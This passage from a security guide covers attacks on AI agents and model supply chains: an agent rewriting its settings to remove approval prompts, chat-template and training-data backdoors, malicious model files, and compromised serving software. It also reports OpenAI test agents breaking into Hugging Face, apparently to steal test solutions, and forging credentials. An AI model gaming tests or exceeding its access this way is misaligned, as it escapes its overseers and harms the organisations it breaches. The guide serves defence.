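Hooks can also spread with a project. Yassin and Rapoport (2026), in *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier*, found that a later version of the malware added several files to every branch it could reach in a repository. The files set up two hooks, one that ran the malware when a developer opened the project in VS Code and another that ran it when a Claude Code session began. A colleague who copied the project could therefore run the malware without installing any package. npm had turned off installation scripts by default in July 2026, but this did not affect hooks already in a repository.

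An attacker can use settings to remove approval prompts as well. The best-known case is a flaw in GitHub Copilot, the coding agent owned by Microsoft, which has the number CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Copilot could edit files in a project without asking, and one of those files contained a setting that turned off all confirmations. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains the attack:

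1. Copilot reads a malicious instruction in source code, a web page or an issue.
2. It adds the setting to the project's settings file, which needs no approval.
3. The setting takes effect immediately.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command without asking the user.

Every step after the first works only if the agent can change the rules that restrict it. Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, at least two other researchers also found it, and Microsoft fixed it that August. Rehberger also pointed out that Copilot could edit files that launch programs or add tool servers. On a computer with several agents, one agent can edit another's settings in the same way.

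Check Point found similar flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings run a command as soon as the agent opened the project. Anthropic has fixed them, but attacks through configuration files are a recurring problem. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released three patches in six months for such attacks.

### Defences and what they cost

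The most direct defence is to stop the agent from writing to its settings and instruction files. The harness or the operating system has to enforce this, since a model can ignore a rule in its prompt. This restriction would have stopped the Copilot attack at the second step. It should cover the files of every agent on the computer, including files that don't exist yet, because an attack can create a new AGENTS.md.

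With this restriction, users have to add tool servers and update instruction files by hand, which many now ask the agent to do. It also doesn't stop malware running under the user's account from editing the files directly. A company can prevent that by letting only administrators change the files, but developers then need an administrator for every small edit.

An owner can't write-protect an agent's memory without switching it off. Switching it off is sensible if the agent mostly reads outside text and has little reason to remember it. Otherwise, the harness can ask the user before saving anything. Huang and colleagues tried a weaker version of this by reminding the agent in its prompt not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation. The table shows how often the agents saved the calendar rule anyway.

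| Format of the source | Claude Code, before | Claude Code, after | OpenClaw, before | OpenClaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 96.7% | 84.4% | 100% | 66.7% |
| PDF | 83.3% | 6.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Image | 65.6% | 2.2% | 50.0% | 0% |

The reminder worked well for PDFs and images but poorly for plain text. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent opens PDFs and images with a tool, which makes it more likely to treat their contents as untrusted. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference, and both agents still followed the rule about 97% of the time. This is a good reason to check notes before the agent saves them.

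A confirmation enforced by the harness should work better, but neither study tested one. It would also interrupt the user often, and people may approve a note that sounds reasonable. According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin said in 2025 that better models might eventually need fewer confirmations, but that users still had to watch the agent's actions carefully.

If the harness recorded where each memory came from, it could apply stricter rules to notes from less trusted sources. For example, it could mark every note from a session in which the agent read a stranger's web page. If a marked note later entered the context window, the harness would require approval before the agent sent an email or changed a file. This would close the loophole that memory creates in Meta's Rule of Two.

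Yang and colleagues recommend recording each note's origin but didn't test this. The main difficulty is that agents read outside text in most sessions, so most notes would be marked and the approvals would become routine. Summaries make this worse because a summary must carry the marks of every source it combines. If the harness loses a mark, as CaMeL did in Choi and colleagues' tests, the protection disappears without anyone noticing.

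Kasabji also recommends that unverified memories expire. This limits how long a poisoned note can stay active, even if the owner never recognises it as malicious, but expiry will also delete useful notes that nobody has verified. The expiry period should start when the text first arrives. Otherwise a payload like the one in *Zombie Agents* would never expire, because it keeps saving new copies of itself.

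Teams can review changes to instruction files and settings the same way they review code. Yassin and Rapoport say this review has to cover every branch of a repository, because the worm they studied wasn't limited to the main one. Tenable recommends storing a hash of each file, a short code that changes whenever the contents do, and blocking any AI task if the hash no longer matches. This catches edits that might otherwise go unnoticed, but it also stops work after every legitimate edit. If the hash is taken after an infection, the malicious version will pass the check.

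Reviewers need more than antivirus software to check these files. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found malicious settings and skills that few or no scanners had flagged, and they recommend having an AI system read the files for meaning. Google, their employer, sells such a system. Attackers have begun to interfere with this kind of scanning. Tenable found malware that started with requests for help making weapons of mass destruction, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to read any further. If a scanner refuses to read a file, a person should therefore review it.

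As a defence, most coding agents already ask whether the user trusts a folder before they apply its settings. The user decides once, but the folder's contents can change afterwards, which is how Downloads became dangerous in Forever's tests. Users can avoid that case by keeping agents out of Downloads and reading any instruction file they didn't write. The harness could also ask again whenever an instruction or settings file appears or changes, but this would produce more prompts, particularly in shared projects, and people may stop reading them.

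Trusting a folder also doesn't make every file in it safe. In AI Now's attack on Claude Code and Codex, the malicious instruction was in an ordinary README, which doesn't trigger the trust prompt. When an agent runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask for approval. Backslash Security found that Codex's unattended mode followed AGENTS.md without asking.

One Codex workflow ran the agent twice in the same folder, with more permissions the second time. An attacker could get the first run to write an instruction file, and the second run would trust it. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* reports that OpenAI fixed this by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs. Isolation is a better solution than another prompt because it keeps the file from reaching the later run.

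## Checking model files before loading them

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, rather than renting one from a company such as Anthropic, has to download its weights, often from Hugging Face, a public hub with more than 2.5 million models. Like a software package, the download can be malicious, in three ways. The file can run code on the host when a program loads it. A template stored with the weights can add hidden instructions to the model's input. The weights themselves can contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A scanner built for one of these dangers will usually miss the other two.

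### Files that run code when loaded

Python programs often save objects in a format called pickle, and PyTorch, a popular library for building models, uses it to store weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out:

1. An instruction names a function, and Python imports it.
2. Further instructions supply the function's inputs.
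3. Another instruction calls the function.
4. The result becomes part of the rebuilt object.

An ordinary model file might name a function that assembles a table of numbers. An attacker can instead name one that runs a system command, and Python will call it while loading the file.

Many scanners compare the functions a file names with a list of forbidden ones, but such a list is never complete. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) notes that more than a hundred packages on PyPI, Python's public registry, can also run code. A scanner also has to find the pickle data. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways in which five machine-learning frameworks load pickle data, and existing scanners entirely missed 19 of them. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that got past the hub's scanners, apparently because their author had compressed them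 with 7z instead of the usual ZIP. PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them, and at least one looked like a trial run.

Pradhan and colleagues tested five tools on 3,000 malicious files, which they made by adding harmful code to 1,000 real models in three ways. They also ran the tools on 3,000 popular models that were probably clean.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious files caught | Clean files flagged |
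|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Looks for forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Checks the file against a list of allowed functions | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Refuses to load anything outside its allowed list | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and records what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling caught everything, but it also flagged 94% of the clean models, so its warnings mean little. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan did better than the public one because it also uses an allowlist. It marked examples of two of the three attacks as suspicious.

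PyTorch turns its weights-only loader on by default, and two of the attacks work only if the victim turns it off. Some legitimate models also require this, so a request to turn it off may not look suspicious. The remaining attack replaces a permitted Python component with a malicious version, and the loader caught only 39 of the 1,000 files that used it. However, the victim has to install the attacker's package first, and a malicious package can usually run code by itself. The attack is therefore less of an advance than it appears from the detection rate, but it shows that the same file can be safe on one computer and dangerous on another.

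Pradhan and colleagues also cite two earlier searches for malicious models on Hugging Face. One found 91 among about 760,000 models (roughly one in 8,400), and the other found 14 among 12,793 (roughly one in 900). The searches used different samples and detectors, and neither count includes malicious models that the detector missed.

### What safetensors removes, and what it leaves

The safetensors format stores weights without instructions. The file starts with a header listing the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, and the rest is the numbers themselves. A program that reads the file has no function to import or call, so this kind of attack isn't possible unless the program has a flaw.

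Safetensors doesn't cover the other files in a repository. Some models need custom Python code, and Hugging Face's Transformers library will run it if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. An attacker can also ask people to run a script.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which someone copied the description of Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI model, and added instructions to run a loading script. The script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, the command installed malware that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. The attacker could switch to different malware by editing the text on that site, without changing the repository.

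The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says the numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated. So the number of victims is unknown, and a model's popularity is poor evidence that it's safe. Another account had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script, under names that suggested well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

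### Chat templates with hidden instructions

A chat template is a small program that adds role markers to a conversation before the model reads it. It runs every time someone sends the model a message. In GGUF, a common format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights, so most users never see it.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed how an attacker could download a model, change only its template and upload it again. If *m* is the conversation, *T* the original template, *t* a trigger phrase and *p* a hidden instruction, the altered template *T*′ does the following:

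*T*′(*m*) = *p* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains *t*

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise

The altered template inserts the hidden instruction as a system message before the owner's system prompt. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. Without the trigger phrase, the model receives the same text as it would from the original template, so no test that omits the phrase can reveal the attack.

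In one experiment, the phrase was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible wrong answers. Across 18 open models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The mistakes were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model said a doctor instead of a priest.

The attack also worked on agents. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a poisoned model that was triggered by the words on a payment form. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Most of the failures with Qwen3-8B happened because the model overlooked the hidden instruction or ran out of room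 to reason, so the lower figure isn't good evidence that it would refuse the instruction.

Spotlighting made no difference because it marks tool output, which doesn't contain the hidden instruction. CaMeL's privileged model would presumably receive the instruction too, although CaMeL's policies might still block some of the resulting actions. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that inserts the instruction directly before the user's message or the system prompt.

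Hugging Face's scanners didn't flag a poisoned file that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, but the file's altered template contained only ordinary text and conditions. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, hadn't committed to a fix when the paper came out.

This attack is much easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, as long as someone looks at the template. The owner can extract the template and compare it line by line with the one the model's publisher released. Companies often customise templates for good reasons, so someone has to read the differences rather than reject every changed file. Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, which seems few enough for the hub to review them all. Automatic scanning for suspicious conditions would also help, but an attacker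 can evade it by encoding the trigger phrase.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts its training text better. If an attacker adds documents in which a rare phrase always comes before odd behaviour, the model can learn to connect the two. The phrase hardly ever appears elsewhere, so the model otherwise behaves normally. Someone who has the weights can also train them further or edit them directly. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), for example, builds backdoors by reprogramming normally dormant neurons.

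Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

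Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but 100 documents weren't enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker could plausibly publish that many web pages, but would still have to get them into the training data.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and not very useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

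Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They poisoned the first stage of training for three models, then turned each one into a command-line agent using only clean data. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change, and stated that certain file paths called for a command that downloads and runs a script. The trigger was any path containing the word "anthropic", so a victim could activate the backdoor with a normal request.

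The largest model, with four billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The chance on any one attempt would be lower. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5%. On prompts without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored about the same as clean models on capability tests.

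This attack used far more poison than the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), or about 100 million, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000. With roughly 500,000 poisoned tokens, the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked. These results therefore don't show that 250 web pages are enough to plant a reliable backdoor in an agent.

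Further training on clean data can sometimes disable a backdoor, but it isn't a reliable way to fix a suspicious model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean examples of preferred answers disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. The same method left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged. The two studies planted different behaviours at different stages, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

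Owners who fine-tune a model also have to check their training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a few poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor on their own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples helped the model learn that the trigger distinguished the poisoned ones. Owners who review examples one at a time can therefore underestimate the danger of the whole set.

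### Looking for a backdoor in finished weights

Standard benchmarks are little help in detecting hidden triggers. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) trained agents to leak data when certain words appeared together. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, but the agents' scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for the trigger without knowing what it is. The scanner relies on three common properties of backdoored models:

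- They tend to memorise their poisoned training data. Giving the model the special markers from its chat template can make it reproduce fragments of that data, including the trigger.
- They react to the trigger in an unusual way. The model focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- They often respond to part of the trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

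The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how well they fit these properties. It only has to run the model, not train it. It needs the weights, so it can't check a rented model. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and recommends using it alongside other defences.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are the most encouraging detection results so far, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would mean 25,000 false alarms across Hugging Face.

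The scanner is less reliable when the backdoor's output varies. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. Hu and colleagues' backdoor should be easier to find because it produces a nearly fixed command. But many different file paths can trigger it, and the poisoned documents varied widely, so the model may have memorised less for the scanner to recover.

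Other detectors have had more trouble with false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The method flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models because they were trained with a different learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. A correction fixed this, though for one model family the threshold still depends on a single clean model. In an initial test reported in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner identified all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious.

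Some methods find only clues to a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". Its method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but a person could use them to guess what to try next.

### A loading procedure

The owner should choose safetensors files from the model's original publisher. If only a pickle file is available, they should keep PyTorch's weights-only loader on and reject any model that requires turning it off. Most GGUF files come from volunteers rather than the publisher, so it's safer to convert the publisher's files to GGUF in-house.

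The next step is to verify the files' hashes and signature. The expected hash has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because a fake repository can list the correct hash of its own malicious file. The publisher signs the files with a private key, and anyone can check the signature.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any format and size and checking their signatures. HiddenLayer, which helped develop it, says it can sign a collection of files, so one signature can cover the template and scripts as well as the weights. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that to check a model, the user gives the tool the signature, the identity they expect and the service that confirmed that identity. The user has to give the right identity, because whoever made the fake Privacy Filter repository could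 have signed it under their own name.

OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard, describes a signature as a record of a model's origin and integrity. It proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model behaves well. If an attacker poisons the training data, the publisher may unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor, much as TanStack's genuine release process produced attestations for malicious packages. Many files also have no signature, and Fogel and colleagues found that people generally redistribute GGUF files without one.

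Before loading a model, someone should read its chat template and any custom code. They should question any template that checks the user's message for a particular phrase, and any loading script that needs internet access. They should also pin the repository to one version, so that the files they read are the ones the program will load.

The first load should happen in a sandbox with no network access and no credentials. There, the fake Privacy Filter script couldn't have fetched its command or found any passwords to steal. But a first load without suspicious activity is only weak evidence of safety, because malware can detect that it's in a test environment and do nothing. The malware in the Privacy Filter case checked for several kinds of virtual machine.

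Finally, the owner should run a backdoor scanner and test the model on the agent's real tasks, using fake versions of its tools. The tests should include file paths, company names and stock phrases that appear in the agent's normal work, because ordinary text like this triggered both Hu and colleagues' backdoor and the poisoned templates. If the model came from a third party, running the same prompts through the publisher's original can reveal differences. The tests can't cover every trigger, so a model that passes them should still get only the permissions its job requires.

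## Securing the serving software, the model gateway and the system prompt

Even after an owner has checked a model's files, an attacker can target the software that runs the model. In a company, a request usually passes through several programs before it reaches the model. The application adds the system prompt, which it may read from a database. A gateway chooses a model and attaches the key for that model's provider. The inference server, which is the serving software, then loads the weights and runs the model. A company that rents its models leaves the inference server to the provider but still has to protect the other parts.

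| Part | What it handles | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Every prompt and every answer | All users' traffic, and the power to change the answers |
| Gateway | Requests from many applications, and the keys for each provider | Every key, and usually the traffic as well |
| Prompt database | The system prompts | The standing instructions of every later session |

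An attacker who controls the inference server can make it return tool calls that the attacker wrote, without having to fool the model. The fake gateway in Forever's test on Claude Code worked the same way.

### How one flaw spread through several inference servers

Large models often run on clusters of machines, and the parts of an inference server have to send each other messages. Many servers use a messaging library called ZeroMQ for this. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models, received these messages through a convenience function that unpacks them with pickle. Pickle data can name functions for Python to call, which is how malicious model files run code. Here the same weakness was open to the network:

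1. The server opens a socket, a point where it accepts connections, for messages from its other parts.
2. An attacker who can reach the socket sends pickle data of their own.
3. The server unpacks the data without checking who sent it, and Python calls the function it names.
4. The attacker's code runs with the server's permissions.

Oligo then found nearly identical code in other projects. The table shows how each had responded by November 2025.

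| Project | Flaw number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Replaced the vulnerable V0 engine with V1 as the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that each message comes from someone with a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
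| SGLang | None given | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None given | No fix |

These fixes don't give equal protection. With JSON or msgpack, a message can no longer make Python call a function. NVIDIA's fix uses an HMAC, a short code computed from the message and a secret key, and the server rejects any message whose code is wrong. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, but one who has taken over a machine in the cluster may find the key there and be able to attack the rest. vLLM's fix depends on which engine is running, so anyone still using V0 should assume the flaw is present.

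The flaw spread because developers copied code. SGLang's vulnerable file is labeled "Adapted from vLLM" at the top, and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ. Copying is normal in open-source software, but fixing the original doesn't fix the copies. The flaw in a copy may also lack its own CVE number, so vulnerability scanners can miss it.

The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for the original Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of ten. The danger depends mostly on who can reach the socket. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of them clearly on working inference servers. Other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ, and an open socket doesn't necessarily unpack pickle data, so this isn't a count of vulnerable servers. Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but doesn't report any criminal use of it. Oligo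 sells a product that detects such attacks.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. Developers can build it into their own programs or run it as a gateway. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI.

The way in was a security scanner. Datadog Security Labs' *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) traces the campaign back to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their release process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give the company's own account, as its chief executive and chief technology officer. They blame three weaknesses:

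- Every step of the process, from testing to publishing, ran in the same environment.
- The credentials for publishing were permanent, and any step could read them.
- The developers hadn't pinned Trivy to a known version, so the process could pick up a tampered one.

They believe the tampered scanner read the publishing credentials, which the attacker then used to upload packages straight to PyPI. The project's source code on GitHub never changed, so someone who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

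In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a second file, which Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* reports that the malware then collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where many programs keep their keys for model providers. On a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, it also tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install a backdoor on every machine.

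FutureSearch, which makes AI research software, found the malware by accident. One of its engineers was using Cursor with an MCP plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and the plugin installed LiteLLM's new version. A bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. As with TanStack, a better-written payload might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The owner's account closed the public report on the project's GitHub page as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, so the page was little help to anyone looking for a warning. FutureSearch concluded that the attacker very likely controlled the maintainer's account.

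Reports differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's incident report (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. The two download counts average roughly 1,000 and 800 a minute, so they may well describe the same traffic over different periods. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself. Despite its 40-minute estimate, LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package within about five hours of the first upload to check their systems.

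The number of victims is unknown, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs were set to take the newest version. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted the malicious versions. Many people could therefore have installed the malware without choosing to use LiteLLM.

Companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image used pinned versions, and customers of LiteLLM's cloud service were also safe. The published accounts describe stolen credentials, not changes to the requests or answers passing through a gateway. The incident is strong evidence that attackers can get at the keys this software uses, but it doesn't show anyone taking control of agents through a gateway.

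LiteLLM released a clean version on 30 March through a rebuilt process with isolated environments. By then the attackers had moved on to telnyx, another Python package, which PyPI took three hours and 42 minutes to quarantine, longer than it had taken with LiteLLM.

### Writable system prompts at McKinsey

In February 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, used its own agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent had suggested the target. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours.

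According to CodeWall, the agent began with public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli's software accepted requests. Of these, 22 didn't require a login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to the database. It protected the text of each search against SQL injection, but it pasted the names of the data fields directly into the database command. The agent could alter the command by changing those names. McKinsey's scanners had missed this flaw for more than two years.

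The database also contained Lilli's system prompts, according to CodeWall. Anyone with write access could have changed them with a single command, without touching the program's code. They could have instructed Lilli to give subtly wrong financial advice, put confidential details in its answers or ignore its safety rules. Training the model to resist prompt injection would have helped little, because the altered text would have arrived as the system prompt, which the model is supposed to trust most.

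CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten the prompts, but it doesn't claim that its own agent did so. McKinsey (2026) replied that it fixed the flaw within hours. It said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey didn't mention system prompts, so it neither confirmed nor denied that they were writable.

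Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, considers the flaw credible but the claimed scale unproven. CodeWall reported that 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files were accessible but published no screenshots or other proof. Kiledjian points out that an attacker can have access to data without opening or copying it, so CodeWall's claims and McKinsey's reply could both be true. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey staff had read and amended the post before publication. If so, serious errors about the flaw are less likely, but this too is only his account.

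CodeWall's post says that its agent found 95 model configurations and, separately, that the system prompts were in the writable database. It doesn't say how many prompts an attacker could have changed, so it doesn't support the figure of "95 writable system prompts" that The Stack quotes from a security director.

CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because a database can record every change if its owner turns on that feature. A company that hasn't turned it on could find it very hard to tell when a prompt changed or who changed it.

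The underlying mistake was an old one in ordinary web software. *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* (D'Angelo, 2026) argues that AI changed the consequences of the intrusion but not the method of entry. If an application stores its prompts as editable database records, a flaw that would normally expose or corrupt data also lets an attacker change how the model behaves. D'Angelo's company sells testing tools for AI applications, but his argument doesn't depend on CodeWall's disputed numbers.

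### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, mainly an unreleased research model, had reduced safeguards for the tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

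Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intrusion began when a malicious dataset made one of its processing servers run code. The agents took credentials from that server and used them to move into several internal clusters. According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers. They gained full control of at least one, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

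Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and it verified that its published packages and container images were clean. An altered model could have spread to everyone who downloaded it. The breach reached the kind of credentials that can give access to core components, but it led to no known changes to another company's agents.

The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. In a separate test, another model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. Anyone who holds a signing key can create more credentials, so revoking the stolen ones isn't enough. OpenAI had received an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue.

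SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) concludes that once the agents could run code, exposed service credentials enabled most of what followed. It recommends standard remedies, such as giving each service only the access it needs and using short-lived credentials. The attack's speed was new, but these measures would limit a human intruder in the same way.

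### What to fix first

The owner should start by removing from the public internet anything that outsiders don't need to reach. An inference server's internal sockets and internal tools like Lilli should accept connections only from a private network. This step comes first because it's often quick and also protects against undiscovered flaws. It would have kept outsiders from reaching the ShadowMQ sockets, but it wouldn't have protected LiteLLM's users, who installed the malware themselves.

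The parts should also authenticate to each other, since an intruder may already be inside the network. Every endpoint should require a login unless someone deliberately exempts it, so that forgotten endpoints still reject strangers. The software then has to check what each user may see, which a login alone doesn't do. For example, CodeWall says its agent used a second flaw in Lilli to read individual employees' search histories.

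Some intruders will steal a valid credential, so each purpose should have its own key. An application's gateway key can have a spending limit and work only for the models the application needs. A scanner shouldn't be able to read the keys used to publish software. If a key leaks, the owner can revoke it without stopping everything else and can tell where the leak probably happened. Short-lived keys limit the damage further.

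A gateway makes this easier because applications no longer need copies of the providers' keys, but it also puts those keys in one place. A company with a few particularly sensitive applications could give them a separate gateway.

System prompts should be under version control, which records every change and who made it, and changes should go through the same review as code. The running application should be able to read the prompts but not write them, so that a flaw like Lilli's would expose the prompts without letting an attacker rewrite them. The application can also compare each prompt's hash with an approved one before using it, provided the approved hashes are stored where the application can't change them.

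Review slows urgent edits, and it won't work for every prompt. CodeWall counted 384,000 AI assistants on Lilli, far too many to review by hand. A company can reserve strict review for prompts that affect everyone and prevent one employee's assistant from changing the instructions of another's.

Finally, the owner should install security fixes quickly. This comes last because fixes help only with known flaws, and some known flaws have no fix, as with Sarathi-Serve. According to PyPI, tools such as Dependabot exempt security updates from any delay on installing new releases. Teams that have copied code from a project like vLLM need to check their copy by hand, because updating vLLM won't change it.

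## Protecting the weights and the hardware they run on

An attacker who gets past the serving software, or who rents time on the same machine, may be able to reach the weights. The attacker could then copy them and run the model without the owner's limits, which would leave the owner's agents unchanged, or tamper with them, which would change every agent that uses the owner's copy. In a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) lists both theft of the weights and tampering with them as critical safety incidents.

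| | Theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Permission to read the weights, and a way to get a very large file out | Permission to change the stored file, or a way to alter memory while the model runs |
| Data that has to move | Nearly all the weights | Possibly a few bits |
| Whether the owner can undo it | No | Usually, by reloading a clean copy |

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to its models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document. Nobody had taken the weights. Theft would have been hard to undo because the model would have been running on someone else's computers, where Anthropic couldn't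 switch it off.

Stealing the weights can also help an attacker take over the owner's agents. With a private copy, the attacker can test any number of prompt injections without the owner seeing the failures, then use the most effective ones on those agents.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure of protection against theft comes from the research organisation RAND. RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to attack stored weights, from simple trickery to a military takeover, and proposed five security levels. The full report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues), defines each level by the attacker it should stop.

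| Level | Attacker it should stop |
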